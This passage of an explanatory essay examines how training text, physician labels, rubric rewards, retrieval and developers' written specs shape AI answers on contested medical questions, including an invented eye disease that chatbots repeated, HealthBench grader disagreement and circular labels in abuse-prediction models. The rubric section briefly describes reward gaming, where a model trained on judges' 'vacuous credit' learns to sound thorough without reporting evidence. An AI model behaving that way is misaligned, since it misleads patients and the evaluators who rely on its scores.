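| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Few doctors think that magnets treat arthritis, but in all three collections most of the documents that took a side said they do. The documents supporting the twelve claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and seldom from peer-reviewed research. Magnet sellers have a reason to write about magnets, and rheumatologists rarely write about them. Even on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, 17% of the Dolma documents that took a side disputed that it is safe and effective.

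The models' answers depended on how a question was worded, not only on what most of the text said. Jia and colleagues tested the claims on four general-purpose models, all small by current standards. When the question was direct, such as whether there is any evidence that chelation (a treatment for metal poisoning) treats cancer, 85% of answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", only 54% of answers denied it and 31% supported it. Models with extra training on medical text did no better on direct questions, where 17% of their answers supported the claim.

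The gap may come from the way models learn to continue text. Pages that discuss whether there is evidence for chelation are probably more sceptical than pages that explain how chelation works. The wording of a question would then lead the model to produce text like one kind of page or the other. Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The paper does report a link between the support ratios and the models' answers. None of the three models with public pretraining text denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest ratios. But across all twelve claims, the rank correlation between ratio and answer was only 0.28 (1 is a perfect match), which could easily be chance with so few claims. The evidence was much stronger for medical abbreviations, where the correlation between how often an abbreviation appeared with its meaning and how often a model interpreted it correctly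 ranged from 0.56 to 0.72. So frequency seems to matter a good deal for undisputed facts, but its effect on disputed claims is less clear.

Pretraining text also contains little of what doctors write about their own patients. The abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appeared 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only about 12 documents in Dolma used it in that sense. A model therefore learns about medical opinion on ME/CFS mostly from journals, guidelines, news and patients' blogs, and very little from the notes of doctors who treat it.

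Most of the twelve claims are refuted rather than contested. Qualified people have written on both sides of contested diagnoses such as chronic Lyme disease, so the disagreement would remain in the training text even if a developer removed the blogs and shops.

### An invented disease

Keeping only research papers would not be a complete safeguard either, because text can look like research when it isn't. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, which she attributed to blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recounts mentioning it in a few blogs and then posting two preprints, which are papers that no reviewer has checked. She named the lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates as "the Lying Loser". She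 stated in the methods section that the entire paper was made up, and in the acknowledgements she thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it an interesting and relatively rare condition, according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026), and Google's Gemini advised people to see an eye doctor. One tool gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, as Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the likelier causes and mentioned her screen.

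Bixonimania also fooled some researchers. A paper in *Cureus* cited it as a genuine condition, and the journal later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more inclined to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after figures.

In Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School says that AI systems are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing. The bixonimania experiment is only weak evidence for this, because Osmanovic Thunström did not invent another disease and publicise it only in blogs for comparison. The dates also suggest that the preprints were not always necessary. To Vima dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and Straight Arrow News dates the earlier preprint to 26 April. Copilot had probably found the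 blogs through a web search, since developers could hardly have pretrained a new model so quickly.

Bixonimania also had no opponents, because people don't write papers denying a disease they haven't heard of. Almost everything a chatbot could find about it therefore described it as real. Chronic Lyme disease as a whole is disputed, but some narrow claims within that dispute meet little opposition. For example, nearly all the papers about how Lyme bacteria might survive treatment support chronic Lyme disease, so the training data of a model trained on them would contain very little disagreement.

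By spring 2026 ChatGPT was describing bixonimania as probably made up or a fringe idea, while Perplexity, an AI search engine, still described it as an emerging disease. OpenAI and Google said their newer models were better. Perhaps they are, but by then journalists had published articles explaining the hoax, so a model could give the right answer by repeating them.

### Majority labels and separate labels

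When doctors label cases for a classifier, the developer has to decide how to handle their disagreements. Suppose 100 doctors read the same patient record, and 70 say the patient has the disease. The developer could record the majority's answer as a single label, "yes", or record all 100 answers separately.

Training usually penalises the classifier by −ln p when the label is "yes" and by −ln(1 − p) when it is "no", where p is the probability it gave to "yes". With a single "yes" label, the penalty keeps shrinking as p approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. With all 100 labels, the average penalty is

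−[0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)]

The average penalty is smallest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. A classifier that output 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 1.39, compared with 0.61 for one that output 0.7. Training on the separate labels therefore lets the classifier learn how divided the physicians are, which the majority label leaves out.

Developers can rarely afford 100 physicians per case. Suppose a developer has many similar cases, 70% of physicians would say "yes" to each, and three randomly chosen physicians label each one. The majority of the three will say "yes" in about 78% of cases, so a classifier trained on the majority labels will learn to give "yes" a probability of about 0.78. With eleven physicians per case, it will learn a probability of about 0.92. Taking a majority vote among more physicians therefore makes the classifier more confident, even though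 the profession is still split 70 to 30.

Keeping each physician's label separate has its own problem, because some of the 30 physicians who said "no" might say "yes" tomorrow. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with borderline changes and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A "no" can be a considered dissent or a lapse, and a count of labels does not distinguish them. The two researchers still favour keeping every label, because an evaluator could then distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians.

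Even at its best, a figure of 0.7 is the probability that a physician would say "yes", not that the patient is ill. These probabilities can differ greatly when no independent test can check the label.

### Rubrics and rewards

A chatbot's answer about chronic Lyme disease may run to several paragraphs. A yes-or-no label is not enough to score such an answer, so developers increasingly use rubrics. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for the individual conversations. HealthBench also has a smaller set of 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians validated for important behaviours such as referring emergencies.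 These criteria cover 3,671 of the conversations.

*Medmarks* describes HealthBench's accuracy measure as factual correctness and "alignment with medical consensus". On most questions, the factually correct answer is also the consensus answer. The two arguably differed for ME/CFS in the summer of 2021, because NICE's published guideline still supported graded exercise on evidence that NICE had already judged inadequate in its draft update.

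A second language model, called a judge, usually does the scoring. It reads the answer and decides whether each criterion is met. If criterion k is worth wₖ points, and mₖ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a typical score is

Σ wₖmₖ / (sum of all the positive wₖ)

Suppose a rubric on chronic Lyme disease gives 7 points for saying that the main guidelines advise against more antibiotics for fatigue alone, 4 for suggesting a search for other causes, and 3 for asking whether anyone documented the infection. It subtracts 8 for recommending months of antibiotics. An answer that reports the guidelines and suggests a search for other causes would score 11 of 14 points, or 0.79. An answer that explains the four trials accurately, suggests the same search and asks about the infection, but never mentions a guideline, would score 7 of 14, or 0.5. A panel of ILADS clinicians could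 write an equally clear rubric that rewarded the opposite advice.

Developers can then use the score as a training reward. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and reinforcement learning trains the medical model to increase a reward calculated from those marks. The method, GRPO, has the medical model write several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

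Reinforcement learning can turn a divided opinion into a uniform answer. Suppose that 70% of physicians would reward answer A and the other 30% would reward answer B. A model that always gives A is rewarded 70% of the time, while a model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is rewarded only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving A, even if every physician's vote counts separately. Developers often reduce this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

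Physicians' time is expensive, so some developers have language models write the criteria as well. In the influential *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models turned a reference answer for each medical question into 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Any view of a contested diagnosis in the reference answer becomes the standard for the model in training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses a smaller set of general criteria across many questions and reports results competitive with training on criteria that people wrote for each question.

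*ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps rubric criteria on which several models agree, because a single model's rubric may be idiosyncratic. This should catch mistakes that only one model makes. It probably does less against mistakes that the models share because they were trained on much of the same text. In those cases, their agreement is little better evidence than one model's output.

Judges also make their own errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies one, "vacuous credit", in which the judge gives a high score for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. A model trained on such scores could learn to sound as if it had covered the evidence for long antibiotic courses without reporting any.

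Rubrics can also differ from what doctors do. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark in which each case has 30 criteria written by physicians. Other physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored their answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average. Eleven leading language models met between 40% and 52% on the full benchmark, but a GPT-5.1 judge scored them, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The physicians' low score suggests that a rubric describes what doctors think an ideal answer would contain, rather than what they tell patients.

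### What the graders disagreed about

OpenAI also had physicians grade answers against HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, to compare the judge model's grades with theirs. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians graded the answer.

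The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians grading at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is roughly 0.37, which is low for criteria that physicians had approved as a group.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the sources of variation in the met-or-unmet labels. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance and the choice of criterion 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. So the disagreements do not come mainly from a few harsh graders or a few badly written criteria. Neither medical specialty nor another model's numerical representation of the text's meaning helped much in predicting the disagreements.

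The paper overstates inconsistency in physicians' judgement by attributing the full 81.8% to it. Labels also vary because some answers meet a criterion and others don't, even when physicians agree about each answer. If two graders disagree 22% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, disagreement between graders makes up about 60% of the total variance, which is still a lot, but a good part of the 81.8% comes from the difference between good and bad answers.

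A separate group process had sorted some of the conversations into three categories: no uncertainty, uncertainty that more information could reduce, and uncertainty that it could not. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders disagreed in each category.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases on which graders split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only uncertainty in the medicine itself | 13.4% | 1.01 |
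| Some missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

When information was missing, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). Real medical uncertainty was associated with no detectable increase, although the data are compatible with odds anywhere from 18% lower to 25% higher. The three categories together explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so even missing information accounts for little of it.

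The graders judged whether an answer met a criterion, not whether a diagnosis was correct, so their judgments don't show that doctors agree about contested medical questions. An IDSA specialist and an ILADS clinician could agree that an answer "acknowledges uncertainty" about persistent infection and still give the patient opposite advice.

The numbers support this reading, since the average split rate across the three groups is 19.2%, exactly the rate that Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench's hedging criteria, which cover expressing uncertainty appropriately. The cases in the table are therefore almost certainly the hedging cases. If so, the result shows that physicians agree about how to word an answer to an uncertain question as readily as an answer to a settled one. When information is missing, they have more to disagree about, such as whether the chatbot should have asked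 a question before answering.

The sorting may also have left out the hardest disputes. Physicians had to agree that a question was medically uncertain before it could enter the middle group. Many people on both sides of the chronic Lyme dispute think the answer is fairly clear, so a question like that might never have been labeled uncertain. Agreement on wording seems the most likely explanation for the odds ratio of 1.01, but nobody has shown that it is correct. To test it directly, researchers could have physicians record their own view of the diagnosis as well as their grade for the answer.

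A model trained on such criteria could become very good at phrasing uncertainty in ways most doctors accept, but a score for phrasing would not show whether it had weighed the evidence correctly. The answer "Experts disagree about this" might satisfy nearly every grader and still leave a patient who has been exhausted for a year no better informed.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, a 2025 critique in which Mutisya and colleagues object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of version-controlled clinical guidelines. The objection has some force, because a criterion's 7 points show that a physician thought it important, but not whether it rests on several large trials or on habit. If each criterion came with a guideline reference and a GRADE rating, developers could reward a confident answer only where the evidence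 was strong. They would also have known which criteria to rewrite when NICE changed its advice on ME/CFS.

Basing a rubric on graded guidelines would not remove opinion, though. For Lyme disease, a developer would still have to choose between the IDSA's guidelines and ILADS's.

### Retrieval from papers and guidelines

Many doctors now use systems with retrieval. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a survey of more than a thousand physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature.

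A typical retrieval system converts the question and each document into a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. It then ranks the documents by cosine similarity,

cos θ = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d is the document's. The result is close to 1 when the two are about the same thing. Nothing in the formula measures whether a study was randomised, how large it was or whether later work contradicted it.

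Alex Knapp, a student at the University of Chicago, explains in Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* how a system that retrieves papers by similarity can favor the old view after medicine reverses itself. For years, cardiologists put stents in the narrowed arteries of patients with stable angina, until a large trial called COURAGE challenged the practice. For some time afterwards, papers supporting stenting still outnumbered those questioning it. If 40 papers took the old view and 5 the new one, and all were equally similar to the question, a system that retrieved ten would on average get about nine supporting the old view.

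Knapp also cites Javadi and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted one another, because the model blended the contradiction into its answer without pointing it out. Her essay is an opinion piece and does not test any product. A reader showed it to OpenEvidence, which replied that it gives priority to guidelines, recent work and better study designs. That may be true, but a chatbot's description of its own design is not good evidence of how it works.

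Prioritising guidelines helps with outdated papers. A system that put NICE's current guideline first would stop recommending graded exercise for ME/CFS, even if many older papers supported it. But the system would follow whichever body its developer trusts. If the collection contains the IDSA's guideline and not ILADS's, the chatbot will probably present the IDSA's position as the medical consensus. If it contains both, cosine similarity will hardly distinguish them, since both are about treating Lyme disease. A rule that favoured government pages might now send patients to ILADS's directory through HHS.

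Retrieval has one advantage over the other stages because the user can often see the sources. Knapp advises doctors to be suspicious if a tool cites papers from 2011 and nothing from the last two years. Nobody can run a similar check on what a model learned in pretraining.

### Developers' written instructions

Some developers also publish documents that describe how their models should handle disagreement with experts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in their training. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence and reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason to, and it considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid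 controversy a breach of honesty.

These instructions would rule out repeating the IDSA's or HHS's position on Lyme disease simply because of who they are. They would also seem to rule out merely stating that doctors disagree, if the evidence favours one side. But the constitution also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people. Following that advice could lead a model to present a false balance. The constitution leaves such conflicts largely to judgement, and Anthropic may add more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice.

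OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI summarised an earlier update under headings that included "Seek the truth together". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists rules from that version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Provide information without giving regulated advice". An objective point of view on chronic Lyme disease could mean the majority's view, a neutral summary of both sides or an independent assessment of the trials, each of which would lead to a different answer.

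The earlier Model Spec also ranked instructions, with OpenAI's platform rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Most of its guidelines were defaults that developers and users could override. Even users could change the rule about an objective point of view, and developers could change the rule about regulated advice. A clinic that believed in persistent infection could therefore build a Lyme chatbot with different defaults from ChatGPT's, as long as it followed the platform rules.

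These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but the models may behave differently. Anthropic warns in its preface that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. A company's intentions may also conflict with how others score its model. If Claude disagreed with most specialists about a contested diagnosis for good reason, it would be following the constitution, but it could lose points on HealthBench for failing to align with medical consensus.

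## When the training label is the disputed judgement

A classifier learns only from its labels, so written instructions to follow the evidence have no effect on it. Suppose a hospital wants software to estimate whether an injured baby is a victim of abuse, because its own doctors disagree about such cases. The developer labels past cases with the diagnoses those doctors made. Each is a circular label, a training label produced by the same disputed judgement that the model is meant to test. The software can learn to predict the doctors' probable diagnosis of the next baby, but not whether that diagnosis would be correct.

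### Why more data does not help

If tired doctors sometimes tick the wrong box at random, a larger sample will still show the underlying pattern. The errors in circular labels are different because they depend on the same findings that the model uses as inputs. For babies with a given set of findings x,

P(label "abuse" | x) = s × P(abuse | x) + f × (1 − P(abuse | x))

Here s is the share of true victims whom doctors label as abused, and f is the share of other babies whom they label as abused. Training estimates the probability that doctors label a baby as abused. To work back to the real probability of abuse, the developer needs to know s and f, and estimating those requires cases where someone knows the truth by other means.

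Suppose 60% of babies with a certain pattern of bleeding are victims of abuse, and doctors diagnose abuse in all of them and in three-quarters of the rest. Then 90% of the cases will be labelled as abuse, and a model trained on those labels will estimate the rate of abuse at about 90%. With 100 such cases, the estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 cases the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points, but the estimate is still about 30 points too high.

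### The mainstream view of abusive head trauma

Abusive head trauma is probably the clearest medical example. The CDC defines it as an injury to the skull or its contents in a child under five, caused by an inflicted blow, violent shaking or both. Doctors used to call it shaken baby syndrome, until the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) recommended the broader name in 2009. Three findings closely associated with it are known as the triad: bleeding beneath the tough membrane around the brain (subdural haemorrhage), bleeding at the back of the eye (retinal haemorrhage), and brain swelling or malfunction.

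The mainstream view is that a trained team can usually recognise abuse. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Technical report is first extensive compilation of decades of research supporting diagnosis* (2025) describes how specialists take the family's history, examine the child, run tests and consider alternatives such as accidents, bleeding disorders and birth injuries. Suzanne Haney, a co-author of the technical report, says doctors diagnose abuse the way they diagnose any other condition. She points out that babies who cannot yet crawl very rarely have bruises or broken bones, so a baby who has them needs a thorough evaluation. Child-abuse paediatricians train for three extra years. Sandeep Narang, the report's lead author, says paediatricians often rule abuse out.

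Most doctors who see children with suspected abusive head trauma accept the diagnosis. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Revised Policy Summarizes a Decade of Evidence Supporting Diagnosis* (2020) cites a 2016 survey at ten leading American children's hospitals, in which 93% of physicians called abusive head trauma a valid diagnosis. The AAP describes the remaining debate as "philosophical" rather than scientific.

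But a doctor can think the diagnosis valid and still doubt that colleagues apply it correctly. The American Society of Pediatric Neurosurgeons endorses the AAP's report and compares press attacks on the diagnosis to the tobacco industry's campaigns against science, but concedes in the same statement that establishing the diagnosis in an individual patient "is not straightforward". *A critical review of the American Academy of Pediatrics technical report* accepts that assaults injure babies' heads and disputes only whether medical findings alone can reliably identify the cases. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many individual diagnoses in a training set are correct.

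### The critics' case

In *Feigned Consensus*, Findley, Risinger and colleagues attack a 2018 consensus statement on abusive head trauma. The statement held that the medical validity of the diagnosis was not controversial and that courts should take such statements as evidence of general acceptance. The critics quote the AAP's own 2009 paper, which said that few paediatric diagnoses "engender as much debate". Several of them help run innocence projects, which work to overturn wrongful convictions, so they are not neutral either.

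Their dispute with the mainstream turns largely on where the link between the findings and abuse came from. Binney (2023), in *Methods of Inference and Shaken Baby Syndrome*, went back to the papers of the 1960s and 1970s. The early researchers started with babies who they were sure were victims of assault, and recorded that many of them had bleeding around the brain and in the eyes. John Caffey, a radiologist, gathered 27 such cases and drew particular attention to babies whose nanny had later admitted to shaking them. This is real evidence that bleeding is common in abused babies. A doctor with a new patient needs to know something else, namely how likely abuse is given the bleeding:

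odds of abuse given bleeding = prior odds of abuse × P(bleeding | abuse) / P(bleeding | no abuse)

The early papers contain almost nothing about the last term. Caffey mentioned a series of infants with subdural bleeding, 54% of whom had no history of trauma, but he did not treat those infants as having bled from something other than trauma.

Narang's reply to the charge of circularity is that a circular argument can only reinforce an existing belief, and doctors did not always believe that these findings meant abuse, so something else must have persuaded them. Binney answers that the early argument was tentative rather than circular. The argument was that shaking would explain the bleeding, so doctors should consider it. By the 1980s other researchers were reading this suggestion as a rule, and studies that used the rule to sort their patients then seemed to confirm it. This history seems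 plausible, though a rule with weak origins could still be true.

A review by Sweden's health-technology agency also identified circular reasoning as the main flaw in the research. *Throwing the baby out with the bath water* objects that the reviewers rejected 28 relevant papers, many of which included children with injuries at several sites. It argues that no competent radiologist looks at the brain in isolation, and that a doctor who deliberately ignored relevant medical information would fall below the standard of care. This is a good answer to the claim that doctors diagnose abuse from the triad alone, but a weaker one to the charge of circularity, because a study of bleeding and fractures is still circular if doctors used those injuries to decide which children to count as abused.

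### Looking for an independent label

Thiblin, Andersson and colleagues (2020), in *Medical findings and symptoms in infants*, tried to avoid the problem by selecting cases without using the medical findings. They searched Swedish hospital records from 1997 to 2014 for cases in which someone had seen or filmed an infant being shaken, or a carer had volunteered that it happened before any scan or eye examination. Of the 36 infants they found, 30 had no medical findings or symptoms. One infant, born prematurely and possibly struck as well as shaken, had both fresh subdural bleeding and extensive retinal bleeding.

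The researchers originally concluded that their results did not support the idea that shaking alone causes such bleeding in a healthy infant. The journal's *Expression of Concern* (2024) states that a descriptive study without statistical tests cannot support that conclusion. The corrected conclusion is only that shaking can occur without causing the bleeding. Nobody could check how violent most of the episodes were, and a parent who sees a partner shake the baby and goes straight to hospital may well be reporting a milder episode than the ones that kill.

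Even if every detail is accurate, the study estimates how often shaken babies bleed. A classifier has to estimate how often babies who bleed have been abused, and that rate can't be worked out from 36 infants, hardly any of whom bled.

In *Agreements and disagreements regarding “shaken baby syndrome”*, Lynøe and Eriksson (2022), who are critics of the diagnosis, agree with an opponent that circular reasoning carries a high risk of bias. They also agree that confessions could help researchers avoid it, provided the confessions are detailed, documented and free of pressure from the legal system.

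### Cuellar's statistical analysis

In *Statistical Issues in the Diagnosis of Shaken Baby Syndrome/Abusive Head Trauma*, Cuellar (2025), a statistician and criminologist, argues that nobody can measure the diagnosis's accuracy because researchers have no independently verified record of which children were abused. Babies cannot testify, and carers have reasons to lie. Cuellar also rules out confessions and convictions as verification, since some of each are false, but does not claim that the diagnosis is fake. Excluding all confessions seems too strict, since even Lynøe and Eriksson would accept some.

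Court decisions make the circularity worse. A doctor may diagnose abuse after hearing the child-protection team's conclusion. The diagnosis helps to secure a conviction, which researchers then record as confirmation of the diagnosis. Doctors who later see the same findings have one more "confirmed" case to learn from.

Convictions and acquittals are both poor labels for whether a child was abused. ProPublica describes a Wisconsin day-care provider whom prosecutors charged with homicide after a four-month-old boy died. The judge barred the prosecution's expert from telling the jury that the cause was abusive head trauma, and the defendant pleaded guilty to neglect for leaving the baby and other children alone for over an hour. Recording this case in a database as a conviction would not show whether she shook him. In another case, a jury acquitted a father, and the prosecutor pointed out that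 the verdict did not mean the jury thought nobody had abused the children.

Doctors also get little feedback on these diagnoses. A doctor who misdiagnoses pneumonia may find out when the antibiotics fail, but no treatment reveals whether someone shook a baby, so a doctor who gets that diagnosis wrong would probably not find out. ProPublica reports that the head of a Minneapolis centre, whose team handles about 700 suspected abuse cases a year, testified in 2023 that she could not recall ever having wrongly diagnosed abusive head trauma. She may never have made that mistake, or she may have made it without learning of it.

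Details about the family can also influence the label. Cuellar gives the example of a doctor who takes a mother's glance at her watch for indifference, and cites an experiment in which forensic pathologists were more likely to call a child's death a homicide when the child was Black and the carer was a man the mother had dated than when the child was white and the carer was the grandmother. Pathologists have criticised the experiment heavily, and some of the difference could reflect the participants' beliefs about which carers are more often violent. A model trained on such rulings would learn the pattern whichever explanation is correct.

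The threshold for diagnosing abuse differs between states, hospitals and types of facility, according to Cuellar. The CDC tried to standardise the diagnosis by convening experts, who produced 23 pages of billing codes. Its report doesn't say whether the organisers invited any dissenters. The AAP notes that reported rates are highest in the Midwest and lowest in the Northeast. A developer with only the diagnoses couldn't tell whether adults in the Midwest injure more babies or doctors there diagnose abuse more readily.

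Cuellar concludes that nobody should use these data to build models that predict abuse, and that doctors should record the findings, list the cause as unknown and report any suspicion to the authorities. The advice about models follows from the analysis, but the advice to doctors needs a further argument because an unmeasured error rate is not necessarily high.

### A model that predicts abuse

Researchers had already built such a model. Maguire, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the probability of abusive head trauma*, pooled six studies of children under three with an injury inside the skull. There were 1,053 children, 348 of them labelled as victims of abuse. The model is a logistic regression:

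ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

Here p is the estimated probability of abuse, and each x is 1 if the child has a particular feature and 0 if not. The six features are retinal haemorrhage, rib fractures, long-bone fractures, seizures, bruising of the head or neck, and apnoea (pauses in breathing). Raising e to the power of a feature's coefficient gives its odds ratio, the number by which that feature multiplies the odds of abuse.

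The odds ratio for apnoea was 6.89. If a child's other features implied a 20% probability of abuse, apnoea would raise it to about 63%, or to between 34% and 85% across the confidence interval of 2.08 to 22.86. For children with one or two of the six features, the estimated probability ranged from 4% to 97%, depending on which they had. For children with any three, it was above 85%. The model therefore often estimates that abuse is unlikely, and doctors who used it might at least treat similar children more consistently.

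All these are probabilities of the label. The most trusted labels went to cases in which abuse was confirmed at a case conference or in court, admitted by the perpetrator, or independently witnessed. An admission or a witness can be independent of the medical findings, but case conferences and courts usually weigh the same fractures and haemorrhages that the model takes as inputs.

In the slide talk *Statistical Questions About Shaken Baby Syndrome/Abusive Head Trauma*, Cuellar (2024) adds that the data Maguire's team used came from six physicians and that many of the clinical features were missing. The team filled the gaps statistically. But if doctors examine the eyes and X-ray the skeleton mainly when they already suspect abuse, then which data are missing depends partly on their suspicions.

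The team later tested the model on 198 new patients, 65 of whom had a diagnosis of abusive head trauma, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Validation of prediction tool for pediatric head trauma etiology* (Gray and Carr, 2015) reports that the model identified 72.3% of the children with the diagnosis and cleared 85.7% of those without it. These figures imply that the model matched the recorded diagnosis in about 161 of the 198 cases, or 81%. If doctors had wrongly diagnosed abuse and the model agreed, the case would have counted as a success.

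Simple arithmetic shows how little an agreement score can reveal. Take a model that matches a panel of doctors in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and suppose that the panel is right in 70 of them. The model and the panel differ in five cases. If the panel is wrong in all five, the model is right in 75 cases, and if the panel is right in all five, the model is right in 65. Its true accuracy therefore lies between 65% and 75%, and the agreement score cannot say where. In general, if a is the agreement rate, q is the panel's accuracy and the two add up to at least 1,

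a + q − 1 ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − q|

A second model that matched the same panel in only 75 cases could be right in anywhere from 45% to 95% of all cases. It could be far more accurate than the first model and still score lower on any benchmark that measures agreement. For the Maguire model, nobody knows how accurate the recorded diagnoses were. If we assume 90%, the model's 81% agreement with them would mean a true accuracy of between 71% and 91%.

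The model's output has since become evidence for the judgement that helped to train it. The 2018 consensus statement, as Binney quotes it, cites the 85% figure for three or more features in support of the diagnosis. Defenders could reasonably say that the labels are only partly circular, since a case conference may have heard a confession or seen evidence from the scene. The National Center on Shaken Baby Syndrome (2025), which campaigns to prevent these injuries, says that doctors weigh clinical findings together with the history and the investigation's results. That helps to rebut the charge that they diagnose from the triad, but it also means that the label may contain a detective's opinion, which is not among the model's six inputs.

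The Japanese study *Characteristics distinguishing abusive head trauma from accidental head trauma in infants* acknowledges that its classification is open to circular bias and uses a child guidance centre's decisions to try to reduce it. That may improve the labels somewhat, but the centre is still making a judgement about the same children.

### Dissociative identity disorder in medical records

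The same problem could arise in psychiatry even if nobody sets out to label cases. A patient with dissociative identity disorder has two or more distinct personality states and recurrent gaps in memory. Some clinicians doubt that the disorder exists, and suspect that these patients are pretending or have picked up the idea from a therapist. In *Scaling injustice*, a psychiatrist's defence of the diagnosis, Akinlade (2026) says that patients wait an average of 6 to 12 years for it and receive several wrong diagnoses in the meantime.

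Akinlade worries that hospital records now serve as training data. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims to have no memory" of an event puts doubt into the record for the next doctor to read. If the patient's diagnostic codes over eight years are depression, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder, a model trained on them will learn to give similar patients the same three diagnoses.

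Akinlade argues for this effect but does not train or test a model, so its size is unknown. The argument also assumes that dissociative identity disorder is real and that the earlier diagnoses are mistaken, which sceptics deny. A sceptic could make the same argument about records from a specialist trauma clinic, where a model might learn to diagnose the disorder too often. Replacing the general psychiatrists' labels with the specialists' labels would change whose judgement the model reproduced, but the labels would still depend on a disputed judgement.

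### Training on patients' pain

Sometimes a developer can train on something other than the doctors' judgement. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't reflect. A model trained to copy the grades would miss whatever the radiologists miss.

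Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade radiologists gave. The data came from more than 4,000 people who had or were at risk of knee arthritis. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's scores accounted for 43%. The X-rays apparently contained information about pain that the grades left out, and the researchers could find it because the pain scores didn't depend on the radiologists' judgement.

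In later work on the same collection of X-rays, *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks that could predict, moderately well, whether people avoided beer or refried beans. A knee joint doesn't show either of these things, so the networks were probably picking up traces of the X-ray machine, the clinic or the kind of patient who went there. Training on pain scores solves the problem of circular labels, but a network trained that way could still use the same traces, in which case some of the 43% might reflect who the patients were instead of the state of their knees.

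### Which disputes have an independent outcome

A developer who wants to do what Pierson's team did needs an outcome that someone can record without making the disputed judgement. Some contested diagnoses have such an outcome, though it may settle only part of the question.

| Dispute | Independent outcome | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for high blood pressure | Later strokes, heart attacks and deaths | How much risk justifies treatment |
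| Graded exercise for ME/CFS | Activity recorded by a device, return to work | What causes the illness |
| Chronic Lyme disease | Another disease that explains the symptoms | Whether bacteria survive in the other patients |
| Borderline personality and dissociative identity disorders | Self-harm, hospital admissions | Whether the label names a distinct condition |
| Abusive head trauma | Film, or an admission before any scan | Nearly all cases, which have neither |

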